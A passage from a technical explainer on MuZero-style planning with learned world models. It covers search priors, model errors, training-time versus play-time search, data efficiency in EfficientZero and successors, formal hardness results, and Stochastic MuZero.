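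MuZero's selection formula limits how often the search tries unlikely actions. Suppose the policy gives one of two actions a probability of 0.99, and the search has found a rescaled value of 0.6 for it. The other action has a probability of 0.01, and its value counts as 0 until the search tries it. The second action's score is then about 1.25 × 0.01 × √N, where N is the number of simulations so far. This score does not exceed the favoured action's score until N reaches about 2,200. If the policy had given the second action a probability of 0.1, the search would have tried it after about 40 simulations.

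A search of 50 simulations stays close to what the program would do anyway. A search of several thousand starts to include actions the program almost never takes, and the model was trained on few examples of what follows them. This fits the results for *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman*, where Guei and colleagues saw scores fall only after thousands of simulations. Another possible cause is that a longer search also goes deeper along familiar lines of play, where errors build up too.

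The guard also has a drawback, because a short search will miss the best move if the policy gives it a probability of 1%. A longer search will eventually find the move and, with exact rules, show how good it is, but with a learned model the estimate of its value may be wrong.

The prior also doesn't help much in situations that are new to the policy. Hamrick and colleagues trained *Minipacman* programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on others. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then performance dropped sharply. The exact simulator helped more, especially for programs that had seen few mazes, but they still scored far below programs trained on the new kind of maze. With 3,125 simulations, scores began to fall even with the exact simulator. The researchers were left unsure what the model is for, because search needs a reliable policy and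 value function to guide it, and a program that has these in new situations may not need to search.

More recent designs deliberately restrict the search. In *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026), the program considers only actions that its policy proposes and keeps the tree shallow to prevent prediction errors from accumulating.

### Why Go and Atari differ

Part of the explanation is that Go is easier to model than Atari games. The board shows the whole position, and fixed rules determine how each move changes it. An Atari screen shows many moving objects and leaves out information the model would need to predict what happens next, such as how long the ghosts will stay edible.

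To see how the model's predictions deteriorate, Guei and colleagues trained a decoder, an extra network that turns latent states back into pictures of the board or screen. They unrolled the model and compared the pictures with the real game. Adding the decoder had little effect on how well the programs played. In Go and Gomoku, the pictures were accurate for the first few moves and blurry by the 20th. In the Atari games, errors appeared sooner, mostly in small moving objects such as the ghosts in *Ms. Pacman* and the ball in *Pong*. When they unrolled the model through a whole game, the predicted board positions still roughly followed the real ones, but the Atari screens did not.

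A model may still hold information that is missing from a blurry decoded image. In *Breakout*, the decoder could not show the ball even before any unrolling. But the program scored about 359 points, over ten times as many as the human tester in the original MuZero study, and it could hardly have done this without some information about where the ball was. The latent state may have contained the ball's position in a form that the decoder could not use.

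Errors in the predicted values, which Guei and colleagues also measured, matter more to the search. In Go, the error of a single predicted value grew as they unrolled the model. The error was much smaller when they averaged the predictions over 15 or 30 successive steps, roughly as a search does, because predictions that were too high partly cancelled those that were too low. In Gomoku, the error stopped growing at around 0.2, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. In *Pong*, averaging made no difference because the errors all went in the same direction, but they stayed within a narrow range. Such errors are harmless if they are about the same for every action, since they do not change which action looks best.

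Guei and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that search will still find the best move if the errors average to zero. They base that condition on measurements from ordinary games of Go, and it can fail, as the ring attack on KataGo shows.

The decoder also showed that the search tree often contains impossible positions. In one Gomoku search, the program considered placing a stone on an occupied point, and in another branch White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards were blurry, but the values still favoured Black. On average, predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. This suggests that treating the end of a game as an absorbing state works well enough for most searches.

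A network can also learn the rules of chess accurately enough to search with. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model on text records of chess, a chess variant, Connect Four and Hex. Given a position and a move, the model writes out the next position, the best legal moves with their values, or the result if the game is over. The researchers used it in place of the rules in a Monte Carlo tree search. The resulting system played chess at what they call grandmaster level while considering only about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision.

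Unlike MuZero's latent states, these predicted positions are readable. If the model's output breaks the required format, the program gives that node a value of minus infinity so that the search avoids it. This check would not catch a correctly formatted board with a piece on the wrong square, so the search still depends on the model making few such mistakes. Exact rules also contributed a lot to the model, because its chess values came from Stockfish, which used those rules to search ahead.

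Lookahead also helps more in Go than in many Atari games, where a good reaction to the current screen is enough. A policy network cannot memorise the outcome of every ladder in Go. Hamrick and colleagues found that only 9 × 9 Go and Acrobot benefited strongly from search during play, and they suspect that many popular test tasks don't require much planning. Search during play made little difference even in *Sokoban*, which seems to require planning.

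### Planning, or better training

A program can also search during training, to choose its moves and to produce the targets its policy learns from. Hamrick and colleagues switched these two uses on and off separately. The table gives median scores, scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

| Version | Search for training targets | Search for moves in training | Search for moves in testing | Median score |
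|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step ahead | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | One step ahead | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn + Data | Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

A program that searched only in training reached 90.3% of the full score. In the later experiments with longer searches, which left out Go, the usual amount of search during play added 7.4 points. Search in training provides better targets and also chooses better moves, which produce more useful experience. The better targets mattered more for the cheetah, *Sokoban* and Go, while the better moves mattered more for the other five tasks.

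Some of the improvement from One-Step to the next two versions may come from the extra prediction task and not from search, because One-Step trained its model to predict only one step ahead, while all the others trained theirs to predict five. The later comparisons don't have this problem because they are between versions with the same kind of model training. Adding full search for the targets raised the score from 66.7% to 90.3%, and adding search for the training moves raised it from 68.5% to 90.3%.

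He and colleagues suspect that learning a model helps MuZero mainly by giving its network a better internal representation of the game. This could plausibly explain part of the benefit, and it agrees with Muesli's success in Atari. But representation alone cannot explain gains of more than 20 points between programs whose models were trained in the same way. MuZero also uses its model to plan, mostly during training, before the games used to evaluate it.

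The planning needed for training can be very simple. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two moves, the policies were still reasonably good, even in *Sokoban* and Go. Using the selection formula only for the first move, and drawing later moves from the policy, affected the results only in Go. In several tasks, too many simulations in training made the results worse. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that MuZero could learn *Ms. Pacman* with six simulations per move, too few to try every action once. It learned faster and scored higher with more.

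Such short searches can work because each one only has to improve slightly on the current policy. The model therefore only needs to be accurate a few steps ahead, for actions close to those the program already takes, and MuZero's training data cover these cases. The program also plays more real games with each new policy, and training on them corrects the model for the moves the policy now prefers.

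For Atari and similar tasks, the learned model seems mainly to improve training. In Go, the program also gains a lot from searching during play, and it can use searches a hundred times longer than those in training. A robot planning in a building it has never seen would also need the model while operating, and the *Minipacman* results are discouraging for that case.

### Planning with recent world models

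Much of the work in 2026 concerns world models that, like those Tian, Wen and Li tested, are trained without rewards and predict features of future camera images. A planner, usually the cross-entropy method, looks for actions whose predicted result resembles a picture of the goal.

In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned predictions in such a planner with the true results of the actions, keeping the scoring method and the amount of search the same. Success fell slightly, from 87.7% to 85.5%, in Two-Room, where the program must go through a doorway. It rose from 66.2% to 76.8% in a task of pushing a cube to a target. In 86 of the 87 Two-Room failures and 127 of the 139 cube failures, none of the sequences sampled at either recorded planning step reached the goal, so better predictions could not have helped the planner choose one that did.

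Gao and colleagues then added a network trained on demonstrations to suggest where the search should begin and to help score the candidates. With the original learned model, success rose to 99.2% and 94.7%. The demonstrations guide the search much as MuZero's policy prior does. The experiment covered only two tasks and one search budget, and they do not claim that a perfect model would fail with a much larger budget.

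A simple calculation shows how quickly unguided search becomes hopeless. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a task with ten actions, only one of which is right at each step. If a program tries 1,000 random sequences in a perfect model, its chance of finding a correct plan of three steps is

1 − (1 − 1/10³)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

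For a plan of ten steps, the chance is about one in ten million.

Chang and colleagues also found that search can make a program perform worse even when its model is good. They compared two programs for controlling simulated robots, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, whose models were about equally accurate. Search improved the scores of TD-MPC2, which normally searches three steps ahead, on most tasks in one standard collection. Adding the same search to MR.Q, which normally acts without it, lowered its scores on nearly every task in the comparison.

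They trace the damage to the value function. It learns from experience gathered by the search, but its training targets assume that the policy network will choose the next action. The search and the policy network often choose different actions, so the program relies on values for actions it has rarely tried, and those values tend to be too high. Their remedy was to train ten value functions and use the lowest estimate. The table shows average scores for MR.Q without search, with search, and with search plus this remedy and a few smaller changes.

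| Group of tasks | No search | Search | Search with the lowest of ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Search with the remedy clearly beat acting without search on the humanoid tasks. On the DeepMind Control Suite, the remedy recovered most, but not all, of the performance that search had lost.

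Prediction errors still matter in some tasks. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) carried out the plans a planner had considered and compared the real outcomes with the model's ranking. They measured how far the top-ranked plan fell short of the best one, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best plan and 1 means doing no better than random choice. In a maze task, the planner scored 0.61 with one of their two models. When they ranked the plans by the images the actions really led to, the score fell to 0.06, so prediction errors caused nearly all of the shortfall. In Push-T, where the program slides a T-shaped block into place, the same change only lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.53. Similarity to the goal picture was a poor guide there even when it was measured from the true outcome.

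More search still helped a great deal in these tests. A single plan solved Push-T in 12.5% of trials after a search of 320 sequences and in 67.4% after 9,000. By the end of the larger search, the remaining candidates were so similar that the model's final choice made little difference. In the maze, its top-ranked plan succeeded in 75.7% of trials and a randomly chosen candidate in 76.9%. Replanning during a trial also compensated for errors, raising success in the maze from 77.1% to 91.0%.

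Zhang and Li also saw large gains from the larger search on the Wall task, where Tian, Wen and Li had found that success fell when the planner kept refining its plans. The two results may be compatible, because Zhang and Li tested searches of 5 and 30 rounds and could not have seen a peak in between, and because their larger search also sampled more sequences in each round.

The best amount of search therefore depends on the model and the task, and engineers have to find it by experiment. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that compares smaller searches with the full one on the same trials and stops when success is close enough. Across five planners and four tasks, the reduced searches used between 3.3% and 80% of the full search budget. The LeWM planner needed 80% to move a jointed arm to a target, and it succeeded 82% of the time with either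 the full or the reduced search. INTACT, which has a network that proposes actions, needed only 3.3% for the same task, and its success rose from 85% with the full search to 100%. Some reductions lowered success. In Push-T, for example, another planner's success rate fell from 95% to 89%.

A network can also learn to do the planning. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a network that learns how to revise a plan. It matched or beat hand-designed planners with hundreds or thousands of times fewer calls to the world model. The method also uses a learned estimate of how many steps remain to the goal, which solved problems that extra search did not. For example, a spot just behind a wall may look close but take many steps to reach. But the planning network trains entirely inside the world model, so it can learn to exploit the model's errors. Further training on new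 experience reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

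## What it costs to learn the model

Critics of MuZero argue that a learned model only moves the difficulty from planning into learning. This could mean that learning takes a lot of experience and computation, both of which researchers can measure. It could also mean that learning is intractable in the formal sense, with requirements that grow exponentially with the size of the task, so that no realistic amount of experience or computation is enough. For Atari games, the measured amount of experience needed has fallen greatly since 2019. The formal results are harder to apply because most concern the worst possible environments.

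### MuZero's frames and processors

MuZero played 20 billion frames of each Atari game. At 60 frames a second, a person would need 10.6 years to play that much without a break. MuZero learned each of the 57 games separately, so the total comes to about 600 years. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it for 12 hours per game, so the copies of a game together ran about 7,700 times faster than normal play. For each game they used 40 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. They used 32 to play the game and 8 to train the network.

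MuZero used 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training on each board game, partly because it runs 800 simulations per move in board games and only 50 in Atari. It trained on about 2 billion sequences of moves for each board game.

These figures include the data MuZero needs to learn a policy and a value function as well as the model. Learning the model did not increase the data needed for Atari, since programs that learn only a policy and a value function need about as much. R2D2, the previous record holder, used 37.5 billion frames per game, or 20 years of play, for a slightly lower median score.

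MuZero could also use frames inefficiently because they were so easy to generate. In its standard form, it drew only one training sequence for every ten states in the stored games.

### Getting more from old games

A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, uses 200 million frames per game, or 39 days of play. Its stored games include many from early in training, when its network was weak and its searches gave poor results. Reanalyze searches positions from these games again with the latest network and uses the new results as policy targets in 80% of training updates. It also draws an average of two training sequences per state, compared with 0.1 in the first version.

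This works because the program can compute a latent state from the stored frames and plan from there, without restoring the real game to that position.

Reanalyze used a hundredth of the standard version's data, and its median score was 731% of the human level, compared with 2,041% for the standard version. LASER, the best earlier program trained on as little data as Reanalyze, had reached 431%. Reanalyze still needed the same 12 hours and million training steps as the standard version, so it reduced the amount of game experience required but not the computing time.

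*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cut the budget by another factor of 500. It used the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play, per game. The human testers had also practised for about two hours. With this little data, MuZero's median score was only 23%. The paper's own program, EfficientZero, which is MuZero with three changes, reached 109%.

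EfficientZero's most important change is a direct check on the model's latent states. It predicts these states for five steps ahead, compares each with the one its representation function computes from the real screen, and trains the model to bring the two together. The model learns much more from each frame this way, because a latent state has at least a few hundred numbers, while a reward is a single number that in many games is usually zero. A decoder could recover the basic screen from predicted states only if the program was trained with this check.

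EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. In *Pong*, it is easy to predict that a player who stays still will miss the ball, but hard to predict the exact frame on which the point will be lost. The search needs only the total. In a test on stored *Pong* games, predicting totals gave larger errors than predicting single rewards on the training data, but much smaller errors on new data.

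The last change deals with old games, whose rewards reflect the mistakes of an earlier policy and so are a poor guide to what the current policy would score. EfficientZero uses fewer real rewards from older games and estimates the rest with a new search from the point where those rewards end. In *Up'n Down*, this reduced the average error in the value targets from 0.66 to 0.57 for the oldest games tested and from 0.44 to 0.40 for the newest.

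Ye and colleagues removed the changes one at a time:

| Version | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 109% | 194% |
| Without the latent-state check | 34% | 88% |
| Without reward totals | 55% | 148% |
| Without the correction for old games | 84% | 147% |

The latent-state check removes some of the freedom that value equivalence allows, but the tradeoff is clearly worthwhile with two hours of data. With more data, the researchers found that the check still speeds up training, but the correction for old games becomes unnecessary.

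EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) can also control simulated robots, and it relies on its model even more. For older recorded games, it takes its value targets entirely from new searches instead of using the recorded rewards. An inaccurate model would make these targets inaccurate, so the program uses recorded rewards early in training and for its most recent games.

| Program | Frames per game | Playing time | Games | Median score | Mean score |
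|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 57 | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 39 days | 57 | 731% | 2,169% |
| MuZero | 400,000 | 1.85 hours | 26 | 23% | 56% |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 | 1.85 hours | 26 | 109% | 194% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 400,000 | 1.85 hours | 26 | 129% | 243% |

The top two rows cover more games than the others. On the 26 games of the smaller benchmark, MuZero's median after 20 billion frames was about 2,700%, so the extra data still raised scores a great deal. In *Ms. Pacman*, for example, EfficientZero V2 scored 2,251, the human tester 6,952 and the fully trained MuZero 243,401. Two hours of play, 50,000 times less than MuZero used, is enough for roughly human scores in a typical game.

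### Two hours of play in 2025 and 2026

EfficientZero V2 has kept its lead on this benchmark. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), which introduced a program called EMERALD, still named EfficientZero V2 as the record holder. Most recent work concerns programs like EMERALD, which train a policy on imagined games inside a learned model and then play without search. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) presents another, TWISTER. The best of them so far seems to be EASimulus, which Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Observations to Events*. Its model predicts both the next image and where the image will change.

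| Program | Year | Search during play | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Yes | 129% | 243% |
| EMERALD | 2025 | No | 51% | 134% |
| TWISTER | 2025 | No | 77% | 162% |
| EASimulus | 2026 | No | 77% | 182% |

A few very high scores can distort a mean, so researchers now often report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. EASimulus reached 1.004 on this measure, where 1 is the human level. Peng and colleagues call this the first above-human result for a program that learns a model, but they left programs that search out of their comparison. One of those programs, EfficientZero V2, has an interquartile mean of roughly 1.3, calculated from its published game scores.

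Programs that do not plan come fairly close. BBF, a large model-free network, has a mean of 225% and a median of 92%. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five copies of BBF and averaged their value estimates. This raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computation. A single network of about the same total size scored 0.72 and took 14 times as much computation as BBF. These runs used a training setting that needs less computation than BBF's best, so they probably understate what both BBF and the five-copy version can do.

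BBF still does some model learning, because it learns to predict its own future latent states as an extra training task. As with Muesli at larger budgets, predicting the future helps a network learn even if the program never searches.

### Strong players with weak models

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs that score highly after two hours have learned an accurate simulator. They took five programs that train a policy inside a learned model, trained each one normally and then froze its model. Next they trained a new policy from scratch inside the frozen model and tested it in the real game. Scores in *Pong* run from −21 to 21.

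| Program | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

When an unrelated policy played inside the frozen models, the ball disappeared or changed direction for no reason, and sometimes a paddle vanished or did not respond to the player's actions. The games had looked normal when the original policies played them. The researchers also tested four of the programs on all 26 games, and for each program the new policies did worse in at least 22. They trained each original program only once, but the gaps are large and consistent.

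Lu and colleagues suggest that the model only has to be accurate near the current policy, because the program keeps collecting real games and using them to correct the model. When they froze the models partway through training and let the policies continue to learn, two programs got clearly worse and one got slightly worse. Simulus did not get worse, and STORM's results followed no clear pattern, so this can only be part of the explanation.

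None of these programs searches as MuZero does, but He and colleagues found the same pattern in small MuZero programs, whose models were most accurate for the moves they usually made. Two hours of data can therefore train a program to play one game well without giving it a model that a different planner could use. This partly supports the critics. Learning a full replacement for the game's own simulator would take more data than these budgets suggest, though the programs did not need one to play well.

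### What the games provide

All this experience came from games that a computer can run in many copies at once and restart after every loss. A robot taking one action per second would need 28 hours for the 100,000 actions of Atari 100k, which is practical, but 158 years for the 5 billion actions in MuZero's full training. Ye and colleagues say that the amount of data matters less in games than in robotics or healthcare.

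The 28 hours would also cover only one training run. Ye and colleagues trained EfficientZero three times on each game and also tested the weakened versions on all 26 games. On a real robot, every such run would take time and wear down parts.

Wang and colleagues tested EfficientZero V2 on 20 simulated control tasks, using between 50,000 and 200,000 actions per task. With only camera images as input, it scored 726 on average, compared with 499 for DreamerV3. With exact measurements of the robot's joints and position, it scored 723, slightly below TD-MPC2's 741. These action counts are encouraging for use on a real robot, but the tests ran in a physics simulator, which has no worn joints or faulty sensors.

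The benchmark also leaves out some of the hardest games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where MuZero scored 0 after 20 billion frames. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that the benchmark's 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory. Even so, EfficientZero V2 scored 0 in *Freeway*, where a player must cross the whole road to score, and 100 in *Private Eye*, where the human tester scored 69,571.

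In such games, the kind of experience matters more than the amount. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, a model-free program that learns skills for reaching distant parts of a game, such as crossing a room. It learns them from how the screen changes over time, without needing any points. On ten especially difficult Atari games, Wayfarer set a record among programs that learn from a single copy of the game. Its largest gains were in games like *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. A program that learns a model could presumably explore in the same way to find the data it needs.

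### Planning can be exponential even with exact rules

Formal results show how difficult planning remains even when the model doesn't have to be learned. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng, 2002) describes a method that works with any exact simulator. From the current state, the program tries each action several times, because the outcome may be random. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to a fixed depth. It then works back up, valuing each action at its reward plus the discounted average value of the states that followed, and each state at the value of its best action.

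With |A| actions, C samples of each and a depth of H steps, this takes about

(|A| · C)ᴴ

simulator calls. The number of states does not appear in the formula. With a given horizon and accuracy, the method costs the same in a game with a thousand states as in one with 10¹⁰⁰. But the cost is exponential in the depth. With 4 actions and 5 samples of each, looking 3 steps ahead takes 8,000 calls and looking 10 steps ahead takes about 10¹³.

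No method avoids this in every case. For example, a lock might open only after the right sequence of 50 left or right turns and give no sign of progress before then. An exact simulator of the lock is easy to write, but a planner that can only call the simulator, without reading its code, has to try half of the 2⁵⁰ sequences on average. At 80,000 sequences a second, that would take more than 200 years.

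A good way of describing positions does not always help either. Suppose a planner has a list of features, like the piece counts in Shannon's evaluation function, and knows that some set of weights for them gives the exact value of every action, so it only has to find the weights. Gellért Weisz, Philip Amortila and Csaba Szepesvári (2021) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, a planner that must succeed on every such problem needs a number of simulator calls that is exponential in either the number of features or the number of steps, whichever gives the smaller total.

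AlphaZero would fail on the lock too, because an exact simulator doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty of planning. It succeeds at chess because a network can learn to estimate from a position who is winning. Both AlphaZero and MuZero rely on such structure in the games they play.

### How much experience a model needs

The simplest way to learn a model is to keep a table with a separate entry for every action in every state. For this case, researchers know almost exactly how much data a program needs. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Rémi Munos and Hilbert Kappen (2013) showed that finding a policy whose value is within ε of the best takes about

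|S| · |A| / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms, even if the program can choose which states to sample. This is polynomial in the number of states |S|, which sounds manageable. But chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions with some 30 legal moves each. Because its rules involve no chance, one trial of each move would be enough, but that is still about 3 × 10⁴⁸ trials, against the 3 × 10¹² or so moves that AlphaZero simulated in training.

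The number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts in each state. A room with 100 lights has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. Suppose that each of 100 buttons switches one light on or off. A program that records the result of each press in a table would have to try every button in every state, but one that assumes each button always does the same thing could learn what they all do in 100 presses.

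The table thus needs so much data because it has no built-in assumptions about how states resemble each other. MuZero's network has many, such as processing every part of the board or screen in the same way, so what it learns in one corner can apply in another.

A standard argument from learning theory shows how little data a program might need if the rules are short. Suppose that the rules of a game fit into a computer program of *k* bits, and a learner has found some program of that length that correctly predicts all of *m* randomly chosen moves. There are 2ᵏ possible programs. One that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of moves will fit all the examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The chance that any such program fits is therefore below δ if

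m ≥ (k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a program of 10,000 bits, about 690,000 moves are enough to be 99% sure that the error is at most 1%. At AlphaZero's estimated 92 moves per chess game, that is about 7,500 games. Limiting the error to 0.1% would take ten times as many. Even then, the program might get a rare rule wrong, because the guarantee covers only its average error on moves like those in the data.

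However, the argument doesn't explain how to find the right program, and trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them is impossible in practice. Learning a model can therefore require only a modest amount of experience but too much computation to be feasible. Whether it does depends on the rules.

### Rules that no efficient learner can find

Cryptography makes it possible to build games whose rules are intractable to learn. In one such game, 128 lights change after every move, and the game computes each new pattern by encrypting the old one with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can write a short, fast simulator. If the encryption is secure, no efficient learner without the key can predict a new pattern much better than by guessing, however many games it watches. In this game, replacing the simulator with a learned model would turn an easy prediction problem into an intractable one, as the critics of learned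 models suggest.

A value-equivalent model like MuZero's could omit the lights if they did not affect the score. It would still fail if the reward depended on the encrypted pattern.

### The dispute over learning human behaviour

Some researchers believe that an argument of this kind rules out human-like AI altogether. In the peer-reviewed article *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues present a proof that creating systems with human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable. They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". Their theorem is about learning human behaviour, but it would apply equally to learning the rules of an environment, because a learned world model also has to predict outputs from examples.

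They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under idealised conditions. She can draw examples from a distribution D of situations and the behaviours that people show in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given length, such that

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here *s* is a situation of size *n*, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours appropriate in *s*. The fraction is the chance of picking an appropriate behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. This is a very low standard, since the program only has to do slightly better than guessing.

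The proof connects this task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be intractable. The input is a set of bit strings with yes-or-no labels, and the goal is to decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Suppose that Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could treat the bit strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method, and test the resulting program on new examples. It would beat guessing if and only if a perfect program existed, so she could efficiently determine whether one did. That problem is intractable, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

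Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof first uses D for the distribution of human situations and behaviours, and then for any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on the artificial examples of Perfect-vs-Chance, and if it fails on them, it does not solve the intractable problem.

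He supports this with a case where the conclusion is plainly wrong. The mathematics stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no program can learn to classify those photographs, or even to tell dark images from bright ones, yet neural networks have classified them well since 2012.

Guerzhoy considers several ways to repair the proof. One is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are impossible to learn, so some human behaviour is intractable to learn. He doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is small. If they use pen and paper, the data could include the intermediate steps, which may make learning easier. Almost anything can be made unlearnable by leaving out essential information, such as the key to messages encrypted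 with a one-time pad, but he doesn't consider that an interesting problem.

A repaired proof would also need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for the assumptions built into particular learning methods, which can make a method good at one kind of data even though no method is good at all kinds. Van Rooij and colleagues say their idealised conditions make the task easier than it really is, so their result is a lower bound on the real difficulty. Guerzhoy answers that allowing any distribution may also have made the task harder.

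His main objection seems decisive. The theorem shows that no efficient method can learn from every distribution, which computer scientists had known in outline since the 1980s. But he does not claim to have proved that human behaviour can be learned efficiently.

The same reasoning applies to learned models of an environment. The theorems show that no method can learn every environment efficiently, but they don't show whether any particular environment is hard to learn. MuZero learned models of Go and most Atari games, so those environments are learnable. Its success doesn't show that a program could learn a model of a hospital or a kitchen, which may lack the regularities that made Go learnable.

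## Games with chance and hidden information

In chess and Go, each move has exactly one result and both players see the whole board. Backgammon adds dice, and poker has cards that only one player can see. To handle chance, a model must predict several possible results of a move, and DeepMind has built one that does this well. Hidden information is harder to handle because, even with an exact simulator, the search needs something the rules do not provide.

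### One prediction for several outcomes

MuZero's dynamics function predicts a single latent state for each action. If dice or cards affect what happens next, that latent state has to represent several possible situations, which may require different actions. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small game. A player can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest. In the forest, the player meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability, then hugs it or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly bear and 0 for running away.

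A player who looks at the bear before deciding earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, so it is better to stay at home. A model that predicts the reward for "visit, then hug" without representing the bear averages over both bears, and the average depends on the games it learned from. If earlier players chose at random, half of their hugs went to grizzlies. If they made the right choice 90% of the time, only a tenth of their hugs went to grizzlies, and the model predicts 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85.

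| Model | Predicted value of the forest | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| No bear, learned from random play | 0.25 | Home |
| No bear, learned from 90% correct play | 0.85 | Forest |
| No bear, learned from perfect play | 1 | Forest |
| Separate outcomes for the two bears | 0.5 | Home |

The first model undervalues the forest because it leaves out the option of looking before choosing. It picks the right action here, but would pick the wrong one if staying at home had a reward of 0.4. The next two overvalue the forest. Players in their data hugged when they saw a teddy bear, and a model that leaves out the bear can only link the reward to the hug. Rezende and colleagues warn that a medical model could similarly learn that leaving hospital makes people healthy.

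They confirmed the effect by training a policy inside such a model, using data from players who were 90% correct. The policy earned less than 0.6, although the model predicted more. When they used tree search instead, the model's predictions misled the program at search depths of three or more. Shallower searches probably avoided this problem because they relied on a value function, which can give the correct average for the forest without predicting the result of a hug.

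### How Stochastic MuZero handles chance

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which splits each step of the game in two. The player's move leads to an afterstate, and a chance outcome then leads to the next state. In backgammon, the afterstate is the board after one player has moved and before the other rolls the dice.

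Stochastic MuZero keeps MuZero's representation function *h* and prediction function *f*, and replaces the single dynamics function with three functions:

asᵏ = φ(sᵏ, aᵏ)

σᵏ, Qᵏ = ψ(asᵏ)

sᵏ⁺¹, rᵏ = g(asᵏ, cᵏ)

The function φ applies the action *a* and gives the afterstate *as*. The function ψ estimates the afterstate's value *Q* and the probability σ of each chance outcome. Given an outcome *c*, *g* predicts the next latent state and the reward.

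The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the program selects the player's move with MuZero's selection formula, and chance nodes, where it samples an outcome from the probabilities σ. The search can therefore find a different reply to each roll of the dice, while the backup averages over the rolls.

The program has to learn the chance outcomes from recorded games. During training, an encoder network assigns one of 32 codes to the next observation in a game, and ψ learns to predict the probability of each code before that observation is available. The search then draws codes from these predictions, so it does not need the encoder. In a 2022 post with the same title as the paper, Julian Schrittwieser, one of the researchers, describes what the codes came to represent. In backgammon the model used 21 of them, which is the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go it used only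 one, and the program played as well as the original MuZero.

The earlier *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) also used discrete codes for the possible effects of an action. It applied them to chess by treating the opponent as part of an unpredictable environment. Its method clearly outperformed a version of MuZero that learns from recorded games.

### Results in 2048 and backgammon

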